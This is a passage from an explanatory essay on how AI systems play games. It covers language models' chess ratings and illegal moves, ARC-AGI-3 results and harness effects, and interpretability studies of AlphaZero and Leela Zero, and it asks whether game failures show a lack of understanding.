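Dynomight's main explanation, as Willison (2024) summarises it, is the chat format. A completion model continues a game record that looks like the ones in its training data, whereas a chat model receives the record inside a user's message and has to write a reply, which looks much less like a chess book. Dynomight tested this by changing the prompt for GPT-4o, a chat model. After a lot of adjustment, GPT-4o played almost as well as GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. Adding three examples of positions with valid moves was one of the two most effective changes.

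*Debunking the Chessboard* instead blames the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot. Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct can't establish this, because the two models differ in too many other ways. The GPT-4o result also counts against the stronger claim that chat training erased the skill, because three examples could hardly have brought it back.

Neither explanation accounts for other companies' models. Rauno points out that Dynomight found a much smaller gap between completion and chat models outside the GPT family. Those completion models also played badly, so the chat format can't be the whole problem. OpenAI's training data probably contained more chess, or better chess. OpenAI has said that GPT-4's training data included games filtered for players rated above 1800. Most likely, then, OpenAI's models had learned to play from game records, and the chat format made the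 skill hard to elicit.

A text predictor learns from bad players as well as good ones. The chat version of GPT-3.5 played markedly better when its prompt described a game between strong players than when it described one between weak players. A low rating may therefore partly reflect the kind of player the model is imitating.

A network with a standard language-model design can still play chess well. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) describes a Llama network that reached an estimated 2630 Elo after training on chess. It won or drew more than half its games against a version of Stockfish rated at about 2500. But a chess model built on the older GPT-2 lost every game against the weakest Stockfish setting because it kept making illegal moves.

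### Unable to beat a random player

The *LLM Chess Leaderboard* started in 2024 by testing language models against an opponent that picks its legal moves at random. This opponent gives pieces away constantly, so a beginner should beat it easily, but most models could barely compete. Some lost by making illegal moves or otherwise breaking the instructions. Others couldn't win before the game reached its 200-move limit. In the game shown on the leaderboard, GPT-4o Mini reached the limit and drew, with 18 points' worth of pieces to its opponent's 16.

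A draw like that resembles Leela's shuffling but probably has a different cause. Leela shuffled in games it was already winning because its choice of moves didn't depend on how long the win took. After 200 moves against random play, GPT-4o Mini had hardly any advantage to convert.

*LLM Chess* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they move, did clearly better than non-reasoning models, although many leading models still struggled to finish games or win consistently. In September 2025, Saplin wrote in *Can LLMs Play Chess?* that GPT-5 could beat an average player on Chess.com. By then the best models were too strong to be tested only against an opponent that moves at random, so the leaderboard also used an engine with adjustable strength.

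Kaggle's Game Arena, a platform on which models play each other, ran a chess contest in August 2025. The eight models received only text, with no tools and no check on whether their moves were legal. OpenAI's o3 won the exhibition, and each pair of models also played more than 40 games behind the scenes for a ranking, according to Chessdom. A chess column in The Spectator called the quality of play "woeful" but noted that most of the games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification. Almost all the games began with the Sicilian Defence, one of the most written-about openings, and the opening moves often made sense. A model can take those moves from thousands of similar games, but a dozen moves later the position may not appear in any game in its training data.

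The LLM Chess leaderboard lists ratings, costs and how far games got before an error. These results don't show how often a model wins from a winning position, because a failure to finish a won game looks the same as a failure to get ahead. A fairer test would start each game from a position that a tablebase rates as won and have the model play it out against an engine.

### Ratings and illegal moves in 2026

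The most recent figures come from *ChessBench* (2026), a July summary of the ChessBench leaderboard. It is credited to the chatbot Claude.ai, so its numbers are more useful than the argument based on them. It gives each model a rating and a "coherence" score, which is the share of moves that were legal times the share of games with no illegal moves. Neither share can exceed 1, so a coherence of 0.81 means that at most 19 per cent of the games contained an illegal move.

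| Model | Rating | Coherence | Games with an illegal move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1149 | 0.810 | at most 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1119 | 0.890 | at most 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1029 | 0.915 | at most 8.5% |

Only these three models are in the top five on both measures. Claude Fable 5 had a coherence of 0.764 and a rating outside the top five. The lists predate GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship since September.

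The top rating is about 600 points below the estimates for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct in 2023, but the two scales depend on different opponents and test conditions, so the gap doesn't show that models got worse. Illegal-move rates are easier to compare, and by that measure the best-rated model of July 2026 may be no better than the 2023 model, which had a rate of 16 per cent.

According to the summary, language models play weakly because they fail to keep track of the board. The table gives little support for this explanation, because the highest-rated model has the lowest coherence of the three. A player that loses a few games to illegal moves can still have a higher rating if it plays its other games better.

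The main evidence offered is an experiment in which Claude Opus made legal moves 8 per cent of the time on its own and 73 per cent of the time when its prompt listed the legal moves. With the list, the model still gave an illegal move in 27 per cent of cases, even though it only had to copy a legal one. Losing track of the board can't explain those errors, because copying a move from the list doesn't require keeping track of the board.

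Some illegal moves may be errors of notation. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) separately counts answers that a program couldn't read as chess moves. They made up 14.4 per cent of Claude Opus's answers but less than 1 per cent for each of the other models, which included GPT-4o and GPT-5. Most benchmarks count an unreadable answer as an illegal move, though such an answer is little evidence of whether the model had tracked its pieces correctly.

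The chess-trained Llama network used the same general design as the chatbots and played at grandmaster level. This is strong evidence against the summary's further conclusion that the problem is "architectural, not a lack of data".

### The same position, written differently

A more direct test of whether a model understands a position is to present the position in another form. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked six models to evaluate chess positions, then asked again after changing the positions in ways that should either preserve the evaluation or reverse its sign. They used 500 pairs for each type of change and measured accuracy against Stockfish 16.1.

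The models received each position in a notation called FEN, which lists the board row by row from Black's side. Capital letters are White's pieces, small letters are Black's, and digits count empty squares. Suppose White has a king on g1 and a queen on d4 against a black king on g8:

`6k1/8/8/8/3Q4/8/8/6K1`

If we turn the board by 180 degrees, every piece moves to the opposite square and the string reads backwards:

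`1K6/8/8/4Q3/8/8/8/1k6`

White is a queen ahead in both. The researchers used rotation only on positions without pawns, because a rotated pawn would be heading the wrong way. They also reflected positions from left to right, swapped the colours of the two sides, and replaced the notation with a description in English. A fifth comparison used two positions one move apart, where the model's evaluation should change by about as much as Stockfish's.

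All six models failed the rotation test. Hu and colleagues counted a pair as consistent if the two evaluations differed by no more than three pawns, roughly the value of a bishop. Even by this generous standard, the best model, Grok 4.1 Fast, was consistent on only 10.6 per cent of rotated pairs, and DeepSeek Chat on 1.6 per cent.

Many of the errors came from misreading the board. Across the six models, 1,367 rotated positions received no evaluation, compared with 355 of the same positions before rotation. In nearly all the refusals, the models called a legal position illegal, and in 818 they said that one side had more than one king, a mistake that a beginner looking at the board would not make. In most of the rotated positions the white king stood on one of the two rows where Black's pieces start, and Hu and colleagues suspect that the models rely on FEN strings having their usual form.

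The more accurate models were generally also more consistent on the other changes. The table gives average errors in hundredths of a pawn, and the consistency error excludes rotation. The last column shows how many of 500 illegal positions, such as a board with two white kings, each model rejected.

| Model | Error against Stockfish | Consistency error | Illegal positions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
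| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 330 | 194 | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 362 | 186 | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 394 | 207 | 74.0% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 443 | 253 | 44.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 595 | 586 | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 736 | 637 | 55.6% |

An earlier version of the study gave a different impression. A player's blog post on Lichess singled out ChatGPT for its high error on rotated boards, suggesting that an accurate model was unusually unstable. The revised study attributes the high error to the way the average was calculated, which included only pairs where both answers were ordinary scores. GPT-5.1 gave such scores for 366 of the 500 rotated pairs, so most of its failures counted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so for only 48. In most of the others, it claimed a forced checkmate in at least one position, which excluded the pair from the average. GPT-5.1 therefore looked four times worse than Claude, although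 both were consistent on very few pairs.

Rejecting illegal positions is a separate skill, and a high score for it can mislead. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected more of them than any other model. But when the side to move had only one legal move, it claimed a forced mate in 297 of its 437 numerical answers. Stockfish found no mate in any of these positions at the depth used, though a deeper search would find some.

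The rotation test was harsher than necessary. The researchers made the positions by playing random moves and then removing all the pawns, so the positions looked odd even before they were rotated. Five of the six models also answered without writing out any reasoning. The sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did reason and was among the least consistent, but it differs from the others in too many ways to show whether reasoning helps. Chess engines have failed similar tests. In another study, Stockfish's evaluations of equivalent positions differed after a shallow search but became much more consistent after a deep one. The models in the rotation test had no comparable way to correct a wrong initial evaluation.

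### Games without instructions

Unlike chess, which has centuries of written games, the 135 turn-based games in ARC-AGI-3 are meant to resemble nothing in a model's training data. The ARC Prize Foundation released the set in March 2026. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and can press one of five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and the first is easy.

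The score depends on how many actions the player takes. Only actions that affect the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time between them. For each level, the foundation compares the player's count with the median for people who completed that level. According to The Decoder, matching that median earns the full score for the level, using fewer actions earns nothing extra, and later levels carry more weight.

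The ARC-AGI-3 score penalises pointless moves, whereas a chess result ignores them. The penalty also lowers human scores. People have solved every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score only 48 per cent on the public games. The same post notes that the models are not told how they will be scored, so a model may click around freely because it has not been told that extra clicks lower its score.

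The best frontier model scored 0.50 per cent at the release in March, according to the paper's April revision. By the end of July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 per cent and Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16 per cent. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the same kind of test and 99.9 per cent with a different harness.

### What the failed runs looked like

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 recorded runs by the two models, which scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. Most often, a model noticed what an action did but not what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 had found by its fourth action that one key rotated a container and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never worked out that it needed to rotate the container before pouring to copy a pattern shown in the corner.

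The models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated a game about matching keys as Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball. In another game, its guesses switched between Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi. Each wrong guess led to a series of actions that made sense only in the game it had guessed.

Winning a level could reinforce a model's error about how a game worked. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly treating a click as a way to teleport its character. The level was easy enough that the error didn't matter. On the second level, which required pushing and matching shapes, it kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

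Some of these actions were useful, because in a game without instructions, a click that makes no progress can still rule out a theory. Such a click is pointless when earlier clicks have already ruled that theory out, as they had on Opus's second level. Neither model played these games well, so the failures are not examples of brittle competence at the games themselves. They are surprising only because the same models were strong at other tasks.

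The explanations are based on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect how they chose their actions. The foundation used AI coding tools to compare that reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and people then checked the findings. The foundation did not publish counts of each type of failure.

### Memory between actions

OpenAI's engineers suspected that the harness was causing much of the trouble. After every action, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work the game out again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. A picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold only about 42 pictures. A model that spent 37 actions on the first level would soon lose the record of how it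 had solved it.

OpenAI changed both settings. The model kept its reasoning from one action to the next, and when the record grew too long, the software summarised it instead of cutting it off. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. It solved all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

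OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but ARC Prize largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet said that general settings available to every customer are fair, but software built for the benchmark is not. With a harness made by hand for one known game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on that game, when frontier models scored below 1 per cent on the benchmark overall.

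When GPT-6 Astra came out, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for all companies' models, carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long records with OpenAI's own tools. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each level of reasoning effort.

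| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* stresses this result and warns against comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. Like for like, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large gain in a few weeks and one the harness can't explain.

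The bottom rows of the table show that the adapter raised the score by more than 60 points even with no reasoning effort. There should be little hidden reasoning to keep in that setting, so the adapter's better handling of long records probably matters a great deal. Oddly, with the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. Perhaps without private reasoning it wrote more of its thinking in its notes, which the harness kept.

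Other companies' models may gain as much from a harness. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, says that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent with its harness, compared with its official score of 30.16 per cent. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but it fits the results for Astra.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of the levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. It kept notes on rules, plans and positions in its own shorthand, such as a turn number followed by the player's coordinates and direction. ARC Prize found that frontier models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works, whereas it had expected them to solve the games while still taking many more actions. The wasted actions in the earlier runs therefore probably came from wrong theories and lost memories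 rather than from trouble carrying out a plan.

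## Whether such failures show a lack of understanding

When a strong program falls for a trick that a beginner would see through, people often conclude that it never understood the game. The argument has two premises:

1. A player who understood the game would not make this move.
2. The program made this move.

Therefore, the program does not understand the game. This conclusion follows if both premises are true, so the dispute is about the premises and what "understand" means.

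### Which moves count against the program

The second premise is usually true, but there are exceptions. When a Pokémon agent picks a move that is no longer available, for example, the software may play a random one instead. It can also be unclear which part of a program made the move. Leela's search often rejects the policy network's first choice, and *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) reports failures in AlphaZero's policy and value networks that its search hides. A critic who says AlphaZero doesn't understand something should therefore specify whether they mean the network alone or the network with a search of a certain length.

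The first premise is false for moves that do no harm under the program's own objective, as in Leela's 49-move mate with a king and rook. A player who knew the quick way but had no reason to hurry could have made the same moves, and Leela did finish once the delay began to matter. The detour is better evidence of what Leela's designers rewarded than of what Leela had learned.

The same goes for most of the points that AlphaGo gave away when it was ahead. The argument depends on moves that made the result worse, or probably did, such as the wrong cuts to Nim heaps, AlphaStar's repeated retreats, and the endgame moves with which KataGo lost won positions to the exact solver.

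### Performance and competence

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives another reason to doubt the first premise. He borrows from linguistics and developmental psychology the distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when it has to use that knowledge. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. They seem to know that things fall, and drop their toys because they can't control their hands well.

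*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the distinction between competence and performance to language models. GPT-5.6 Sol's results on ARC-AGI-3 illustrate it. The model's score on the public games almost tripled when OpenAI changed two settings in the harness without changing the model, so much of its earlier failure was one of performance rather than competence.

Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between humans and machines fairer. His examples come mostly from image recognition, but similar tests are possible in games.

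| Method | Example from image recognition | Similar test in a game |
|---|---|---|
| Give the machine human limits | Pass images through a model of the human retina first | Make AlphaStar view the map through a camera |
| Give people the machine's limits | Have people label odd images using only labels the network can give | Have people judge a chess position from a line of notation, without a board |
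| Adapt the task to each of them | Show networks fragments of images chosen by testing networks | Tell GPT-4 in text that an attack had no effect, which a person would see on the screen |

In the first example, researchers altered a picture of a cat until networks with an artificial retina classified it as a dog. People who saw the picture briefly tended to make the same mistake. In the second example, people often chose the same labels as the network for images that looked meaningless to them.

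Someone could use this distinction to excuse any failure by blaming an unknown constraint, so Firestone asks researchers to identify the constraint, remove it and test again. He also describes a failure that persisted under fair testing. Nine image-recognition networks could hardly tell whether two shapes were the same or different. On one version of the task, people needed six examples, while the best network was still no better than chance after a million. Because the images were simple and people and networks had the same two answers to choose from, Firestone concludes that the difference between them is deep.

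Riis's Nim experiment is similar, because the network that saw only the current heaps stayed near chance even with correct answers to learn from.

One of Firestone's other examples is less convincing. Many networks classify a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant, but they learn to go by shape if researchers train them on images whose texture gives no clue to the category. This shows that the networks can learn to use shape, as a Pong agent might learn to follow the ball if the opponent's paddle stood still in training. It doesn't show that they could have used shape all along, as Firestone claims. To find out what a trained network can already do, researchers have to leave its weights unchanged, as they did when they made the Sokoban agent wait instead of walking in circles.

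According to Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence*, robot designer Rodney Brooks argues that if a person does one sophisticated task well, we can assume they can do many others, but we can't assume this about a machine. The same reasoning weakens the inference from a program's blunders to a lack of understanding. People usually learn the basics of a game before its finer points, so someone who gets the basics wrong probably doesn't know the finer points either. A program can learn these in a different order or miss some of the basics altogether, so an elementary mistake is weaker evidence about the rest of its play.

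### Kramnik and the mate in one

Strong human players also make elementary mistakes. In late 2006, the world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik lost a six-game match to the program Deep Fritz by 4 points to 2, according to FIDE's *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz* (2006). In the second game, playing Black, he could have drawn by moving his king on move 34. Instead, he offered to trade queens, and the program checkmated him on the next move. Doggers (2006), in *The blunders of Kramnik, Petrosian and Reshevsky*, called his move probably the worst ever played by a world champion.

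ChessBase's *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (6.1)* says that Kramnik thought for a few minutes before the move. ChessBase's *How could Kramnik overlook the mate?* (2006) quotes him as saying at the press conference that he wasn't tired and had checked the line many times since move 29.

A much weaker player could have avoided this game-losing blunder, but it would be absurd to conclude that Kramnik didn't understand checkmate. The first premise is therefore too strong. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, calls the habit of judging other minds against an inflated picture of human ability "anthropofabulation". A critic who expects a program that understands chess never to miss a mate in one is making this mistake.

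Kramnik's blunder may have had a cause similar to distribution shift. The white queen gave mate on h7, protected by a knight on f8. Alexander Roshal, a chess trainer and editor, told ChessBase that this pattern is extremely rare, and that Kramnik would have seen the mate at once if the knight had been on g5 or f6. The knight was also protecting the queen backwards, and Shahade (2006), in *Kramnik Misses Mate in One*, notes that players find backward knight moves hard to see.

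A grandmaster commenting on the game missed the mate too, which gives Roshal's explanation some support. But Roshal offered it afterwards to explain a single move. A proper test would give grandmasters many positions with a mate in one, half with the knight on a familiar square and half with it on f8, and compare how often they missed the mate in each group.

### Errors that an opponent can repeat

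Unlike Kramnik's blunder, many of the programs' failures could be induced repeatedly. Kramnik said he had never missed a mate in one before, and no opponent could have relied on him to do it again, but MaNa lured AlphaStar's army home several times in one game. People who have seen a trick can usually avoid variants of it too, whereas Tseng and colleagues found that versions of KataGo trained to resist adversarial policies still lost to newly trained ones.

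Part of this difference arises because a network with fixed weights gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, and it retains nothing from the last game unless its designers provide a memory. Kramnik would remember his mistake, but if he faced the same position again with no memory of it, he might well repeat it. So when a program repeats an error in the same position, this shows only that it doesn't learn between games.

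Variants are a better test, because they show whether a player has learned something general from the first case. Humans sometimes fail this test too, since many optical illusions, and new versions of them, still fool people who know how they work. But a chess player caught by an unusual mate can deliberately check for unprotected squares around the king. AlphaZero has no comparable way to turn one loss into a rule for later games.

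A failure is stronger evidence of a lack of understanding if the move makes the result worse, and if the mistake persists under fair conditions and returns in new forms after the player has practised against it. A player who fails in this way probably lacks some piece of knowledge about the game, but it doesn't follow that the player has no understanding of the game.

### Human chess concepts inside AlphaZero

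It is hard to tell from a program's moves alone whether it lacks a concept or has it but sometimes fails to apply it. Researchers have therefore looked for concepts inside the networks. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for a wide range of human chess concepts, such as passed pawns, king safety and piece mobility.

Researchers took positions from 100,000 human games and used ordinary software to calculate the value of each concept in each position. They then trained linear probes to predict these values from the network's activations at every layer and at many stages of training.

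They compared these probes with others trained on the raw board, as Bush and colleagues later did for Sokoban. They also trained probes to predict random numbers, to check whether a probe could learn to predict any target.

For many concepts, the probes did better on the network's internal numbers than on the raw board, and they improved as AlphaZero trained. McGrath and colleagues scored the probes on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation scored above 0.75 after ten layers. Another probe detected with high accuracy whether the opponent was threatening mate in one, the kind of threat that Kramnik overlooked. Some concepts, many of them involving pawns, were hard or impossible to read from the network.

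These results suggest that AlphaZero has something like human chess concepts, but they don't show that it uses them. McGrath and colleagues point out that a probe measures only a correlation, so it might be detecting something that tends to accompany the concept. The probes were also trained and tested on positions from the same archive of human games. Their success there doesn't show that the network would recognise a mate threat in the rare positions where programs tend to fail.

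A better test of whether a network uses information is to change the internal numbers that represent it and see whether the network's moves change, as in the Sokoban experiments. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* reports that Leela's network represents the best moves for later turns and that its choice of move depends on them in some positions. In those positions, it is hard to argue that the network only matches the current board to familiar patterns.

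### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

McGrath and colleagues' probes could find only concepts that people had already defined, although their study also included a preliminary search for new ones. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues concentrated on finding new concepts in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can pass on to another to help it solve a task.

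They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves, and looked for patterns in the network's internal numbers that were associated with AlphaZero's plans. To test whether a pattern was useful, they trained an earlier version of the network on example positions and checked whether it improved on new ones. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the rest because those patterns were not clearly more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

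Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. Next, they studied AlphaZero's solutions. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The study gives the results as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
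| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved its bishop to g5 to provoke a pawn move, then retreated to e3. The grandmaster attempting the puzzle had moved the bishop straight to e3 and agreed afterwards that AlphaZero's idea was clever.

If the grandmasters learned these ideas from a few examples and applied them elsewhere, AlphaZero's knowledge must include general ideas as well as good moves in particular positions. But the experiment was small, and the fourth player's score rose by only one puzzle. All four players studied the solutions, so there was no control group to show how much they would have improved through practice alone. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the experiment measured how well the players learned to agree with AlphaZero.

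The method also finds only knowledge that AlphaZero may have and people lack. The argument from failure depends on the reverse, knowledge that people have and AlphaZero lacks. Grandmasters could learn new ideas from a program that still misses something obvious to a club player.

### How Leela Zero reads ladders

A ladder is a simple forced chase in Go. The attacker threatens to capture some stones, the defender extends them by one, and the attacker threatens them again. The stones form a staircase across the board until they reach the edge, where the attacker captures them all. The defender can escape if one of their stones, called a ladder breaker, already lies in the path.

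Most beginners easily learn to read ladders, but ladders are notoriously hard for Go programs, and many programs use a separate routine to work out whether a ladder succeeds. Leela Zero has no such routine. Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, studied how its network recognises a ladder breaker without any search.

Du compared 50 pairs of boards. In each pair, one board had a ladder breaker and the other didn't. The policy network gave the move that continues the ladder an average probability of 39.7 per cent without a breaker and 3.4 per cent with one, so it had learned to avoid the ladder when a breaker is present.

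To find where the network computes this, Du used activation patching. The network has 40 layers, each with 256 channels, and a channel holds one number for each point on the board. Du ran the network on a board without a breaker but replaced some of these numbers with those from the matching board with a breaker. Replacing only channel 118 in the first five layers produced 79.9 per cent of a real breaker's effect, measured on a logarithmic scale. That is enough to lower the probability of the ladder move from about 40 to about 6 per cent, even though the ladder on the board still works.

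Unlike a probe, this experiment shows that the network uses the information, but it doesn't show that channel 118 stands for the idea of a ladder breaker. When Du moved a stone so that there was no longer a ladder, the channel's values hardly changed. Perhaps the channel only registers a stone in a certain direction, and other parts of the network determine whether it matters.

Leela Zero's network also has a less general knowledge of ladders than a beginner does. A ladder can run in any of four diagonal directions, and a person who understands ladders in one direction understands them in the others. The network has a separate mechanism for each direction. It judged ladders much worse when the starting staircase was shorter or longer than the two lengths Du used. Du suspects that long ladders are rare in the training games because strong players seldom play them out.

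Search might make up for some of this. In *How LZ reads out ladders*, the forum user xela distinguishes what the policy network can detect without search from what the program finds by playing the ladder out, which can take about 60 moves. Du's results concern only what the network detects without search.

### Three meanings of understanding

Whether Leela Zero understands ladders depends on what we mean by understanding. One view is that a player understands a game only if it has learned the abstract rule behind the right moves. Correct play in unfamiliar sizes and arrangements would be evidence of this, as would finding the rule's steps inside the player's network. On this view, Leela Zero doesn't fully understand ladders, and a program that cuts a Nim heap to 1 instead of 2 doesn't understand Nim. Kramnik does understand checkmate, since he knew the rule and once failed to apply it.

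This standard works well for Nim and ladders, where the rule is known. It is much less useful for chess or Go as a whole, because nobody knows a short rule for finding the best move in either game, so by this standard no human would understand them.

A second view is that understanding means reliable performance when conditions change. This can be tested without looking inside the player, for example with rotated boards, unusual opponents and opponents trained to find weaknesses. On this view, KataGo's defeats by an adversarial policy that loses to amateurs are strong evidence against its understanding, while Kramnik's single blunder hardly matters. It is hard to decide which changes are fair, though Firestone's methods can help. Reliability may be necessary for understanding, but it doesn't seem to be enough, since an endgame tablebase is perfectly reliable in every position it covers and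 few people would say that it understands chess.

The third view is that understanding comes in degrees and has separate parts. A program can be good at spotting mate threats but bad at recognising a locked position, or play at champion level from the normal starting position without being an expert in every position. Assessing its understanding would require testing each part separately, through its results and experiments on the network. This view fits the evidence best because it explains how AlphaZero can teach grandmasters while its networks have failures that only search hides, and why Leela Zero handles common ladders better than unusual ones.

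But this view is also the easiest to defend against any evidence, because its supporters can attribute each new failure to another missing part. To be useful, it has to predict failures in advance. Du made such a prediction about passing, which is a legal move in Go. The network uses the top edge of the board to store most of its information about whether to pass, but the third row from the bottom also has some influence. Du therefore predicted that the network would be more likely to pass in a position with many good moves in that row than in the same position rotated. It was two to three times as likely to pass, although rotating the board makes no difference in Go.
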